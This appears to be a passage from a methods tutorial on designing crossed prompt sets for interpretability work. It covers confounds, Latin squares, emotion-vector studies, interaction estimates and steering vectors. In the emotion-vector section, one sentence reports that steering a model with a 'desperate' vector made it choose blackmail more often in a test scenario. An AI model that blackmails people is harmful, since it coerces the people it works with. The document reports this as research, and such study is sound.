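*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) uses two factors, the task a model must infer from examples and the token it is currently reading. The share of variance they leave unexplained falls as the model reads more examples and is smaller in later layers. The paper tests separately, with an analysis of variance, whether the two effects simply add up. A small unexplained share does not show this, because the cell means include the interaction between the two factors.

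Arora and colleagues chose their factors rather than using observed ones, and they intervened on the terms instead of only describing them. To test whether the model uses a term for its answer, they subtracted that term from the activation at the last token and let the model continue. They did this for the interaction terms, which Song and Zhong had left in the residual.

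## Writing prompts that fill every cell

The algebra of a balanced set assumes that every formal prompt is equally formal and that formal and casual prompts differ only in the properties the codes record. Whether these assumptions hold depends on how the prompts are written. The usual steps are to define the levels, choose scenarios, write each scenario for every cell, check that the text expresses its levels, match the cells on length and similar properties, and then record the activations.

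### Levels and scenarios

Each level of a factor needs a definition that a writer can follow and a reader can check. "Formal" could mean complete sentences, technical vocabulary, no contractions or many citations. Each of these may shift activations, so the resulting direction will represent whatever combination of features the definition includes.

In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) studied how language models respond to documents that contradict what the models learned in training. They had a model write each document at three levels of formality. The casual version is a LinkedIn-style post with a three-sentence body, an author's job title and a count of reactions. The medium version is an encyclopedic article with at least five citations, and the formal one is an analytical paper with at least eight references and hedged wording such as "suggests". In the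 printed example, the casual version has 120 words and the medium one 581. Changing all these features together suits a study of how a document's apparent authority affects the model's answers. But a "formality direction" computed from the same documents would also be a direction for length, citations and hedging. Defining formality more narrowly, such as by standard spelling and complete sentences with the same content, gives a direction less mixed with these other features.

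The levels should also be equally strong in every cell. Suppose raters score formality on a scale where +1 is the intended formal level and −1 the intended casual level. The medical prompts score 1.2 when formal and −0.8 when casual, and the sport prompts score 0.8 and −1.2. Half of the prompts on each topic are formal, so the set looks balanced if you only count prompts per cell. But the average formality is 0.2 for medicine and −0.2 for sport, so the difference in means is 2a + 0.4b, the same as a 60/40 split would give.

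A good scenario can be written at every level of every factor. "What should I eat the evening before?" works for an operation or a cup final, in either register and either format. Many scenarios fit only one topic (changing a wound dressing, for example, has no obvious counterpart in sport), but a researcher can still write them in every register and format within that topic. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) uses a set of this kind, with six writing styles, four topics and 60 passages per cell, or 1,440 in all. Within a topic, the same neutral content appears in all six styles, so content cancels when the styles are compared. A comparison of topics still depends on which content represents each topic.

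### Why a shared scenario cancels

Let s be the shift due to a prompt's scenario. If the same scenarios occur in the formal and casual cells, the average of s is the same in both and drops out of the difference, just as the grand mean does. If the scenarios differ, the difference in means also includes the gap between the two averages of s. Random assignment makes this gap zero in expectation, but not necessarily in a particular set.

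Writing the formal and casual prompts on the same scenarios can make the estimated difference between them much more precise. Suppose that, in one coordinate, scenarios vary with a standard deviation of 3 and the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 1. With 50 formal and 50 casual prompts on separate scenarios, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × (9 + 1)/50) ≈ 0.63. If both sets use the same 50 scenarios, it is √(2 × 1/50) = 0.20. Separate scenarios would need ten times as many prompts to match that.

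Scenario and register can still interact when every cell uses the same scenarios. Casual wording may change a question about chemotherapy more than one about sunscreen. These differences average out only over many scenarios, so twenty scenarios written once per cell are usually better than five scenarios paraphrased four times per cell.

A language model processes each prompt separately, so it has no memory of other versions of the same scenario, whereas people can remember versions they have already read. In *STRUCTURALCOST*, Nusbaumer, de-Dios-Flores and colleagues (2026) measured how the amount of material between a subject and its verb affects the time people take to read the verb. They wrote 60 sets of six sentences and 30 sets of three, 450 sentences in all. Each participant read a counterbalanced list of 90 sentences, which matches one version from each set.

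Researchers who study models sometimes need a similar rotation for other reasons. They may be writing prompts by hand and unable to write every version, or they may put several worked examples in one prompt, where two versions of the same scenario would otherwise appear together. The standard solution is a Latin square, a grid in which each symbol occurs once in every row and once in every column.

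Take a medical set with three registers, three formats and three scenarios: recovery from knee surgery (A), a course of antibiotics (B) and a blood test (C). Full crossing requires 27 prompts, and a Latin square requires nine. The numbers below are activations in one coordinate:

| | Prose | List | Dialogue | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | A: 14 | B: 13 | C: 9 | 12 |
| Neutral | B: 9 | C: 8 | A: 13 | 10 |
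| Casual | C: 4 | A: 12 | B: 8 | 8 |
| Column mean | 9 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

Each value is the sum of a grand mean of 10, a register shift (2, 0 or −2 from top to bottom), a format shift (−1, 1 or 0 from left to right) and a scenario shift (3 for A, 0 for B, −3 for C). Every row contains each scenario once, so the scenario shifts cancel in the row means, and the formal and casual means differ by 4, the same as their register shifts. If every formal prompt had used scenario A, every neutral prompt B and every casual prompt C, the formal mean would have been 15 and the casual mean 5, a difference of 10.

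Using only one square makes it hard to tell main effects from interactions. Register and format alone predict 11 for formal prose, and the observed value is 14. Here the extra 3 comes from scenario A, but an interaction between formal register and prose could produce the same number. An interaction between scenario and format could also distort the row means. The rotation is therefore suited to estimating main effects when interactions are small. Two more squares, with the letters shifted one column each time, cover the other 18 combinations. In practice each letter would stand for a group of scenarios.

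### Templates, rewrites and instruction grids

Templates give the tightest control. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues, 2026) used them to study word order in Modern Greek. Greek marks grammatical roles with case endings, so the verb can come before or after its subject without changing the meaning. One sentence in each pair follows the pattern "The teacher that the student likes is leaving". The other puts the verb first inside the clause, as in "that likes the student", which in Greek still means that the student likes the teacher.

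A program filled the pattern from a fixed list of 25 masculine and 25 feminine nouns and a few verbs, in the singular and plural. This gave 32 counterbalanced conditions of four sentences each, or 128 sentences. A larger set had 32 sentences per condition, or 1,024. (The paper lists the number of conditions as 2⁴, which is 16, but word order plus the gender and number of each noun would make five two-level factors, and 2⁵ is 32.) Zacharopoulos and colleagues chose templates because naturally occurring sentences with different word orders also contain different words.

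Both members of a pair are identical up to "that", and the model reads from left to right, so activations up to that word can't contain information about the word order that follows. This gives the set a built-in test, because a probe trained on those activations should do no better than guessing unless, say, certain nouns occur more often with one order. The probe stayed at chance in every layer. After "that", probe accuracy was highest in the middle layers and fell towards chance in the last ones.

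The template still left one confound, because putting the subject before the verb is both a specific word order and the standard one in Greek. Probes trained on late layers gave reversed results on early layers. Zacharopoulos and colleagues interpreted this as a shift towards the standard form, but acknowledged that it could be a more general shift towards frequent wording. Templates also limit a study to one kind of sentence, and random combinations of nouns and verbs can sound odd. Templates suit contrasts made by swapping or reordering words, but differences in register usually involve more than that.

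Using models to rewrite text allows richer contrasts. Luo and colleagues had one model expand an answer to an exam question into a passage and another turn the passage into the three formats. The first model received the same instructions for correct and incorrect answers and no label saying which was which, so it had no cue to hedge the incorrect ones. They also varied how much harm an error could do by changing only the request in front of the document. The request was for help with either personal study notes or an emergency department's trauma protocol. Confining a change to one sentence avoids most side effects.

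When a model rewrites the whole text, it also changes whatever it associates with the new level. Formal versions tend to become longer and more detailed, and rewrites of benchmark questions can reveal the answer. Nusbaumer and colleagues also used model drafts, but corrected them extensively by hand. Every version in a set had to keep the same subject and verb, have 13 to 15 words, and be plausible, natural and equivalent to the others. They lengthened short sentences by adding words after the verb, as in "The violinist leaves the stage before the audience loudly applauds the great performance". This matches total length but not the number of words before the verb, which the experiment varies. For activations recorded at the verb, only the words up to that point matter.

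In the third method, the researcher inserts each cell's levels into a standard request, and a model writes a new text from that request. This scales to thousands of cells, but two cells in the same row share only a line of instructions, so their plots, characters and nearly all their wording can differ.

### The emotion-by-topic set

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, April 2026) used such a grid to study how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. It combined 171 emotion words with 100 topics, such as "A neighbor wants to install a fence". Claude wrote 12 stories of about a paragraph each for all 17,100 combinations, which made 205,200 stories. The instructions named the emotion but told Claude not to use that word or its direct synonyms, and to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts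 and setting instead. Without this ban, a vector for "nervous" might have represented little more than the word itself.

The researchers computed an emotion's vector in three steps. They first averaged each story's activations over all tokens from the 50th onwards, assuming the emotion would be apparent by then. This leaves out most of the opening, which may only set the scene.

They then averaged over the 1,200 stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all emotions, which gives the level vector of a balanced crossed set. Because the set is crossed, the vector for "desperate" can't end up representing eviction notices merely because eviction notices make people desperate.

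Even after this, the vectors sometimes responded to things that had nothing to do with emotion. As a third step, the researchers had a model write emotionless dialogues about code, facts and practical tasks, and found the principal components of the activations on these dialogues. They kept as many leading components as it took to explain half of the variance and removed them from each emotion vector. If u is the vector before this step and p₁ to p_K are the components, scaled to length 1, the cleaned vector is

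v = u − (u · p₁) p₁ − … − (u · p_K) p_K

Neutral dialogues vary in subject, layout and vocabulary but supposedly not in emotion, so the directions in which they vary most should be irrelevant to emotion. Removing these directions can remove too much if one of them overlaps with an emotion's true direction. Sofroniew and colleagues found that this step reduced fluctuations from token to token, and that their qualitative findings held without it.

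The first principal component of the resulting 171 vectors correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is), and the second correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal (how intense it is). In a test scenario that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail more frequent, and adding the "calm" vector made it less frequent.

A second set crossed the emotions of two speakers. In ordinary conversation, an excited user often gets an enthusiastic reply, so it is hard to tell whose emotion a vector represents. The researchers therefore assigned emotions to the human and the AI independently, pairing, for instance, an excited human with a melancholy assistant. They found that vectors for the current speaker's emotion were nearly orthogonal to vectors for the other speaker's emotion, and that both were much the same whichever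 speaker was the AI.

### Habits that travel with the emotion

Crossing emotion with topic controls the topic but not how the writer handles it. In the published sample stories, a character named Marcus appears under "desperate", "nervous", "surprised", "calm" and "loving". If he is equally common under all 171 emotions, his effect cancels out when the emotions are compared. Habits that vary with the emotion don't cancel out. For example, characters wipe sweaty palms on their jeans in two of the five "nervous" samples and one of the "desperate" ones, whereas calm characters breathe steadily and speak in even voices.

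A habit like this depends on the emotion. If it adds a shift q to the activations for one emotion, whatever the topic, then averaging over topics leaves all of q in that emotion's vector. More topics or stories don't reduce q, just as a larger sample doesn't correct a 90/10 split. The ban on emotion words probably makes the problem worse, because it pushes the writer towards stock physical signs.

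Whether a racing heart counts as a confound depends on the question. It is part of human fear, but a fear vector that responded equally to a jogger would be misleading. Prompts with frightened and unafraid characters, whose hearts do or don't race, would show which of the two the vector responds to. Sofroniew and colleagues have some evidence that their vectors contain more than stock signs of emotion. They took a message from someone who feels great after taking Tylenol and changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous dose, although nobody in the message trembles. They still expect some confounds from the stories to remain.

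*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google not trained as an assistant. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones from the published instructions, again with 12 in each of the 17,100 cells. He removed generation artifacts from 0.09 per cent of them.

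He then read ten stories for each of 30 randomly chosen emotions. Of these 300 stories, 298 clearly showed the intended emotion, and none contained its banned word or an obvious variant of it. In one failure, the situation implied exasperation but the story never showed it, and in the other, a character meant to be perplexed came across as guilty. With two failures in 300, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.4 per cent, or nearly 5,000 stories. That rate would hardly affect averages over 1,200 stories. One person did all the coding. More importantly, a story full of trembling hands would pass, so the test can't detect habits.

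For the cleanup step, Hollowell generated 500 neutral dialogues and removed their leading components from the emotion vectors, which reduced the vectors' variance by 18 per cent. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.681 to 0.720 for valence and from 0.619 to 0.668 for arousal. These gains are modest and come from comparisons over only 45 emotions. They are consistent with the step's limits, since it removes only directions along which neutral text varies. Neutral dialogues about tasks like sorting a list don't involve sweaty palms, so the step is unlikely to remove a direction for sweaty palms.

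Hollowell also replaced the activations with static embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token before any layer has processed the context. The valence correlation was still 0.48, compared with 0.72 at layer 31, which he used for his main results. Static embeddings contain no information about context, so this correlation must come from the stories' word choice, even though the writer couldn't use the emotion's name. The arousal correlation was only 0.18, compared with 0.67 at layer 31, so most of the arousal structure arises inside the network.

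On ordinary documents, the vectors for different kinds of fear were hard to tell apart. Hollowell found that the 20 strongest activations for each of 16 fear-related vectors, 320 in total, fell on only 72 distinct places in the text. He describes the group as "a single racing-heart detector". He notes that his conclusions apply to emotion as Claude writes it in fiction.

His replication changed the model that reads the stories and kept the writer. To separate the two, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, made the writer a factor. Two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each wrote nine stories for every one of the 171 emotions, and each model then read both collections. The table gives the highest correlation over layers:

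| Reader | Writer | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Valence hardly depends on which model wrote the stories, but arousal does, and by a similar amount for both of the models reading them. So the difference comes from the stories rather than from a model's familiarity with its own prose. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity, but they haven't tested this.

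### Checks before recording activations

Length is the easiest property to match, but a significance test is a poor way to check it. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares political requests to organise with others against requests to act alone. Across 108 matched pairs, the average word count was the same and the average character count differed by half a character. A paired t-test still gave p < 0.001, because the differences varied so little from pair to pair. The standardised difference, which divides the gap by the standard deviation of the lengths, was a negligible 0.078. In a small set, the test is more likely to have the opposite problem and miss a serious imbalance. For activations, the relevant length is the number of tokens up to the recorded position.

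Two texts with equal word counts can have different token counts, because a tokenizer splits rare words and unusual spellings into several pieces. This affects casual text in particular. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) uses single-token key words where possible, and otherwise adds the difference in token count to the regression. Zacharopoulos and colleagues averaged the activations of a word's pieces.

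The token where activations are recorded should be the same in every cell. If formal prompts end in a question mark and casual ones don't, activations at the last token will differ for that reason alone. Ending every prompt with the same line avoids this, as does recording at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Averaging over many tokens, as in the emotion set, reduces the effect of any single token.

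A reader who doesn't know the labels should rate every prompt on every factor to check the levels. Comparing the average ratings of all cells would show, for example, whether the formal medical prompts are more formal than the formal sport prompts. Large sets need a model as judge, and the judge needs checking too. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) tested a judge of formality by rewording its instructions twice and rescoring 120 texts that people had also rated. Scores from the three versions correlated at between 0.77 and 0.94. These correlations show that the judge is fairly stable, but only the comparison with human ratings can show that it measures formality.

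A simple way to check for the writer's habits is to list the words that are much more frequent at one level than at the others. Static embeddings can then show how much of a result those words could explain. A stronger check is to have a second writer write prompts for every cell, although both writers may use the same clichés. *Representation Without Control* (2026) uses a second writer only for testing. It uses 756 matched pairs of prompts to fit a direction for whether a gain or loss is final or still on paper, then tests that direction on 40 pairs written by another model, DeepSeek.

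Ordinary documents provide a further test. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to recognise which of 15 emotions a character had, including emotions the character hid. On held-out dialogues from the same generator, its accuracy was between 39 and 83 per cent, depending on the dialogue type, compared with 7 per cent for guessing. On ordinary documents, it responded weakly, and its strongest responses were to passages with little emotional content. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues.

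Crossing also produces combinations that rarely occur in ordinary text, and the writing can sound strained. In one "loving" story from the emotion set, a man listens at the door to his partner's secret phone calls and feels only a wish to share in her happiness. In a "desperate" story, someone begs a roommate for a fish tank and quotes research on blood pressure. If the model's activations reflect this oddness, and some emotions clash with more topics than others, oddness becomes another confound. Researchers can check for it by comparing the average log probability per token across cells, using a different model from the one that wrote the prompts, and by asking readers how natural the prompts sound. Cells that score poorly need new scenarios or rewriting, unless the combination is impossible.

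*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) avoids forced combinations by dropping the balanced grid. It studies how a model processes programming constructs, such as the word "for" when it opens a loop. The method lists properties of the surrounding code, such as nesting and length, and draws their values at the rates found in real code. The comparison prompts use the same word in another role, for instance inside a comment, and their surrounding properties follow the same distribution. Each prompt is stored with its drawn values, so a researcher can reweight the results to other rates without rerunning the model. The prompts stay closer to ordinary code, but properties that usually occur together may remain correlated, and rare combinations have few examples.

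## Interactions: when a concept's direction depends on the other factors

In a balanced crossed set, the interaction between topic and register cancels out of the estimated register direction, but it remains in the model's activations. If formality shifts activations one way in medical text and another way in sports text, the difference in means averages the two shifts and may resemble neither.

Suppose that the four cells of a small set have these means in two coordinates:

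| | Formal | Casual | Change from casual to formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | (6, 8) | (4, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Sport | (6, 2) | (4, 6) | (2, −4) |

Formality raises the first coordinate by 2 in both topics. It raises the second by 4 in medicine and lowers it by 4 in sport. The average change is 2b = (2, 0), so the main effect is b = (1, 0). The interaction vector is a quarter of the difference between the two changes:

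c = ((2, 4) − (2, −4)) / 4 = (0, 2)

The change is 2(b + c) in medicine and 2(b − c) in sport. The main effect, b, has a cosine of only 0.45 with each change, and the two changes have a cosine of −0.6 with each other.

The same vector c also makes the topic direction depend on register. Going from sport to medicine changes the mean by (0, 6) in formal text and by (0, −2) in casual text. The average, (0, 2), has the wrong sign for casual text.

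How well the main effect describes the individual cases depends on the length of c relative to b. If the two are at right angles, the cosines are:

| Length of c / length of b | Main effect with each topic's change | The two topics' changes with each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.45 | −0.60 |

If c lies along b instead, formality has the same axis in both topics but a different strength. With c = 0.5b, the changes are 3b and b. With c = 2b, they are 6b and −2b, so formality moves activations in opposite directions in the two topics. If b is zero, the difference in means is also zero and gives no formality direction, although formality may change the activations strongly within each topic.

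Large interactions occur in language models. Shu (2026), in *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, used prompts that give two people a colour each, such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue", and then ask about one of them. The two factors are Lina's colour and Niko's colour. In the middle layers, the direction for Lina's colour changed so much with Niko's colour that the cosine between its two versions was negative (−0.38 in GPT-2 Small, −0.82 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and −0.60 in Llama-3.2-1B).

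The product of the two colour codes is +1 when the colours match and −1 when they differ, so the interaction vector represents "same or different". Changing Lina's colour creates a match or a mismatch, depending on Niko's colour. The interaction made up 49 to 82 per cent of the combined squared length of the three effects in those layers. In a grammar task that varied whether two nouns were singular or plural, the corresponding cosines were all positive, from 0.59 to 0.98.

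### When to report the effect within each level

When the interaction vector is short, the main effect is a good summary. When the changes within each topic point in clearly different directions, a researcher should report them separately, along with the length of c. A researcher who needs a formality direction only for medical text should use the one computed from medical text, even if the interaction is modest.

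The average also depends on which levels the set contains. If we added law to the set above as a third topic, and formality shifted legal text by (2, 4), the average change would go from (2, 0) to (2, 1.3), even though the model was the same.

Separate effects are less precise because each uses fewer prompts. With 200 prompts in four equal cells, the standard error of the formality difference in one coordinate is 0.14σ for the whole set and 0.20σ within one topic. In a balanced set, b and c themselves have the same standard error, so detecting an interaction is no harder than detecting a main effect of the same length. (In a set with missing cells, the two can follow the same pattern and become impossible to tell apart.)

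### Separating an interaction from noise

Even when the true interaction is zero, noise makes the estimated interaction nonzero and can make it long. Suppose activations have 4,096 coordinates and the noise in each has a standard deviation of 1. With 200 prompts and no true interaction, the estimated interaction c has an expected squared length of 4,096/200 ≈ 20.

The split-half estimate corrects for this. The researcher divides the prompts into two halves, computes the interaction vector in each, and takes the dot product of the two vectors. Both vectors contain the same true interaction but independent noise, so the noise adds nothing on average, and the expected dot product is the squared length of the true interaction. In the example, the estimate would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.64.

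The halves have to be independent for this to work. If rewrites of one knee-surgery question appear in both halves, the quirks of that question appear in both vectors and don't cancel. Keeping all rewrites of a scenario in the same half avoids this.

### Nouns that are also verbs

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (*Everyone Was Right*, 2026) used split halves to study words that belong to two grammatical classes, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. They asked whether the activation for "walk" as a verb is just the sum of a component for "walk" and a component for verbs, or also contains a component specific to the combination.

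The sentences came from six collections of annotated English text, with about 706,000 words in total. In these collections, 78 words occurred at least ten times as a noun and at least ten times as a verb, and 49 nouns occurred at least ten times as a subject and at least ten times as an object. "Walk" and "walking" counted as different words. A typical word had 15 to 19 occurrences per class.

They averaged the activations over each word's occurrences in each class, giving a table of cell means with words as rows and classes as columns. They then split each mean into a grand mean, a word effect, a class effect and an interaction. They measured the size of each effect with the dot product between random halves of the occurrences, and redrew the halves 200 times to get an interval.

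In simulated data with an interaction share of 10 per cent, this method estimated the share at 10.0 per cent, even when the variance between contexts was 50 times the variance between words and classes. When the data had no interaction, the method wrongly detected an interaction in about 6 per cent of runs.

Houghton and colleagues applied the method to six models with between 125 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Three came from the OPT-BabyLM family, trained on a small amount of text suitable for children, and three from the Pythia family, trained on about a hundred times as much text. At the last layer, the effects had these shares of the variation among cell means:

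| | Noun or verb (78 words) | Subject or object (49 nouns) |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 66–85% | 83–90% |
| Class | 5–10% | 4–8% |
| Interaction | 10–24% | 5–9% |

(The class ranges come from the paper's tables; its main text gives them the other way round.)

The interaction was below 1 per cent at the embedding layer in every model, as one would expect, because "walk" has the same embedding whether it is a noun or a verb. The interaction grew with depth. For nouns and verbs, it ended at 10 to 12 per cent in the BabyLM models and 23 to 24 per cent in the Pythia models.

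These are shares of the variation among cell means only. Among individual occurrences, the particular context accounted for 56 to 72 per cent of the variation, the word for 19 to 38 per cent and the interaction for 2 to 8 per cent.

The interaction was small next to the word effect, but in all six models it was 1.3 to 3 times as large as the class effect, which is the relevant comparison for anyone who wants a noun–verb direction. The shared noun–verb direction therefore accounts for only about 25 to 43 per cent of the mean squared difference between a word's noun and verb activations, and the rest is specific to the word.

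Some of this could come from context, since nouns often follow "the" and verbs often follow "to". Houghton and colleagues trained a linear map on other words to predict a word's activation from the activation just before it. The predictions accounted for 8 to 21 per cent of the interaction, and a nonlinear version gave almost the same result. Many words also differ in meaning between their uses, as "book" does in "a book" and "book a table", so the interaction includes differences in meaning as well as grammar.

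### What remains after removing the shared direction

If a model represented a concept along a single direction, projecting that direction out of the activations would erase the concept. In the 2 × 2 example, projecting out the formality direction means deleting the first coordinate. Formal and casual text then both average 5 in the remaining coordinate, so their averages no longer differ. But within medicine formal text is still at 8 and casual text at 4, and within sport they are at 2 and 6, so anyone who knows the topic can still tell formal from casual text perfectly.

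Houghton and colleagues ran the same test on real activations. They removed the shared class direction from every occurrence and trained a probe for each word, for instance to tell noun uses of "walk" from verb uses. They did this at the last layer of the largest model in each family:

| | BabyLM 1.3B | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| Noun or verb | 90% | 94% |
| Subject or object | 80% | 84% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 50 and 52 per cent. A probe can use a small difference if it is consistent, so the high accuracies don't mean that the interaction is large. The probes also took individual occurrences in context as input, so their accuracy may come partly from traces of the preceding words. Even so, removing one direction clearly didn't remove the concept.

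### Interactions the data did not contain

Part of an interaction can come from the network rather than from the language. Neural networks pass sums through nonlinear functions such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose one word contributes 0 and another contributes 2, and one class contributes −1 and the other +1. The sums are −1 and 1 for the first word and 1 and 3 for the second, so changing the class adds 2 for both words. After the ReLU, the values are 0 and 1 for the first word and 1 and 3 for the second, so changing the class adds 1 for the first word and 2 for the second.

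To measure this, Houghton and colleagues built artificial languages with 60 words and four classes. Each word occurred 24 times in each class, in different contexts. The next-token probabilities depended on a weighted sum of a word effect, a class effect, an interaction and a context effect. The researchers could set the weight of the interaction to zero. They trained small networks with one hidden layer on these languages in 37,800 runs and decomposed the hidden activations.

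The ReLU networks often developed an interaction even when the language contained none. The interval excluded zero in 45 per cent of runs, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. Linear networks can't do this, since a linear function of a sum is a sum of linear functions.

The interactions were tiny, though, with a median share of 0.56 per cent in the widest networks, compared with 10 to 24 per cent in the language models. These networks had one nonlinear layer and transformers have many, so we can't tell from the control how much of the language models' interaction has the same origin. But given the control result, a small interaction is weak evidence that a combination was special in the training text, even if the interaction is statistically clear.

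### Interactions in a model's answers

The same decomposition works on a model's outputs. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) crossed 230 facts, such as the capital of France, with six ways of asking for them, including open questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple choice and true-or-false questions. Ten paraphrases per cell made it possible to distinguish the interaction from noise.

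One study decomposed the log probability that OLMo-3-7B gave to the first token of the correct answer, adjusted for each task's chance level, at 105 points during training. The researchers reasoned that if the model looked up each fact in one place regardless of the task, the log probability should be the sum of a fact effect and a task effect. This additive model was rejected at every point.

| Share of variance | Early in training | Final model |
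|---|---|---|
| Task | 84% | 3% |
| Fact | 3% | 35% |
| Interaction | 4% | 23% |
| Paraphrases | 9% | 39% |

(The final model had only five tasks, because plain sentence completion doesn't suit a chat model.)

This analysis concerns output probabilities, not activations, so its 23 per cent isn't comparable with the shares for nouns and verbs. Factors can also interact in log probabilities when their effects on an underlying quantity, such as the log odds, are additive. Suppose a familiar fact and an easy task each add 2 to the log odds of a correct answer, starting from 0. Making the task easy then raises the log probability by 0.57 for an unfamiliar fact, but by only 0.11 for a familiar one, whose log probability is already close to the maximum of zero. The choice of scale also affected the result here, since the interaction in the final model was 41 per cent without the adjustment for chance.

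A second experiment gives better evidence that the interaction reflects something inside models. Elhelo and colleagues searched for small sets of attention heads and neurons that a model needs for one fact in one task. For facts about official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off such a set cut accuracy on that fact in that task by 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the task. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, changed by at most 8 per cent. The search rewarded this selectivity, but the selectivity also held on paraphrases the search had not used.

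### Which interactions the model uses

A clear interaction in the activations may have no effect on what the model does. Arora and colleagues tested this with their crossed set of prompts, which vary three months, A, B and C. The model has to add the gap between A and B to C. Llama-3.1-8B ranked the correct month among its three most probable answers for 85 per cent of prompts, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing.

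Because the months are crossed, the gap cancels out of every main effect, so anything the model represents about the gap must be in the interaction between A and B. Likewise, anything specific to the answer must be in the three-way interaction.

All three pairwise interactions had a regular structure, with prompts arranged by the difference between the two months. When Arora and colleagues removed each interaction from the activation at the last token, however, only some of the removals mattered:

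| Interaction removed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| A and B | Large drop, mainly at layers 15–17 of 32 |
| B and C | Almost none |
| C and A | Almost none |
| A, B and C | Large drop from layer 18 |

The three-way interaction became organised by the correct answer at about layer 18, where removing it began to matter. When the researchers removed the A–B interaction at layer 15, the three-way interaction no longer grew at layer 18. This suggests that the model first computes the gap and then combines it with the third month.

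The unused structure seems to come from month names appearing together. In two control prompts that mentioned three months but required no gap, all three pairwise interactions were small but still followed the differences between months. The three-way interaction was close to zero.

Arora and colleagues also did the reverse, replacing the whole activation at the last token with the grand mean plus one interaction. The A–B interaction alone was enough to keep accuracy up until about layer 17. In later layers, the three-way interaction alone gave higher accuracy than the unmodified model, perhaps because the other terms interfere with the answer. The model still had access to the months through earlier tokens, and in early layers it recovered even from the mean alone, so only the middle and late layers are informative.

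The same order of events appeared in seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, and for weekdays and musical notes as well as months, although the change was more gradual in the Gemma models. An analysis limited to main effects would have discarded everything the model used to work out the answer in this task.

### Steering along one direction

A steering vector is usually a main effect, so it has the same problem. In the 2 × 2 example, adding the average change (2, 0) to casual medical text moves it from (4, 4) to (6, 4). That is 4 units from formal medical text at (6, 8), only slightly closer than the 4.5 units it started at. Using the medical change on sports text is worse, because it moves casual sports text from (4, 6) to (6, 10), which is 8 units from formal sports text at (6, 2).

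In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a behaviour's direction depends on the question, using 20 behaviours such as apathy or constant talk of cooking. For each behaviour, they crossed five pairs of contrasting instructions with 100 questions, which gave 500 difference vectors. They then divided the average cosine between vectors from the same question by the average cosine between all vectors. A ratio near 1 means the direction is stable across questions, and a higher ratio means it changes from one question to the next.

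Behaviours with higher ratios were harder to steer. The ratio correlated at −0.46 with the best steering score and at 0.44 with the number of trials needed to get close to that score. Removing inconsistent prompts and outliers mainly helped the stable behaviours.

These correlations are moderate, and Robertson and colleagues argue that a useful single direction often exists but takes a long search over layers and strengths to find. An averaged direction can still shift the output as intended in most cases, even if it describes none of them well.

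A vector's effect also depends on how later layers respond to it, and that response can vary even when the activations contain no interaction. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) studied 50 concepts in four models. For each concept, they calculated the direction that would most increase the probability of related words in each context. A concept's directions in different contexts were almost at right angles in early layers, and in most models their cosines stayed below 0.2 in later layers.

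Low cosines alone are weak evidence that a concept's direction depends on context, since many different directions in a large space might work equally well. But when Shafran and Geva used one context's direction in another context, its alignment with the concept was at most 40 per cent of the local direction's, and below 10 per cent in early layers. They also found that a fixed difference-in-means vector could make its own concept less likely in contexts where it was poorly aligned.

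Shu found a similar reversal with the "same or different" vector. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same edit strengthened the model's preference for the correct colour in one set of prompts and weakened it in another, though both effects were only a few thousandths of a logit. In Llama-3.2-1B, the edit strengthened the preference in both sets.

Some newer methods choose the steering vector separately for each input. *IDEEA* (2026) groups activations into clusters with and without the concept, pairs the clusters, and can use the direction for the cluster nearest the current activation. *MetaSteer* (2026) trains a nonlinear function to compute the intervention from the context. When the relevant factor is known, a simpler option is to use a crossed set to compute one formality vector per topic, then apply the one that matches the prompt's topic.

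Removing a concept from every topic requires removing more than one direction. With four topics, the formality changes can span four dimensions, and all four must be removed. Removing them can also destroy other information. In the 2 × 2 example, c lies on the same line as the topic direction, so removing both b and c would erase topic along with register.

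## Factors that stay correlated

When both factors are properties of the prompt, researchers can write prompts for any combination, such as a casual question about surgery. If a factor is something the model does, such as answering correctly, refusing or sounding confident, they can only run the model and sort its outputs, and some cells may stay almost empty. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* studies one factor of each kind. Researchers can choose how harmful a request is, but refusal depends on the model, and models trained to refuse harmful requests mostly refuse those and answer the rest.

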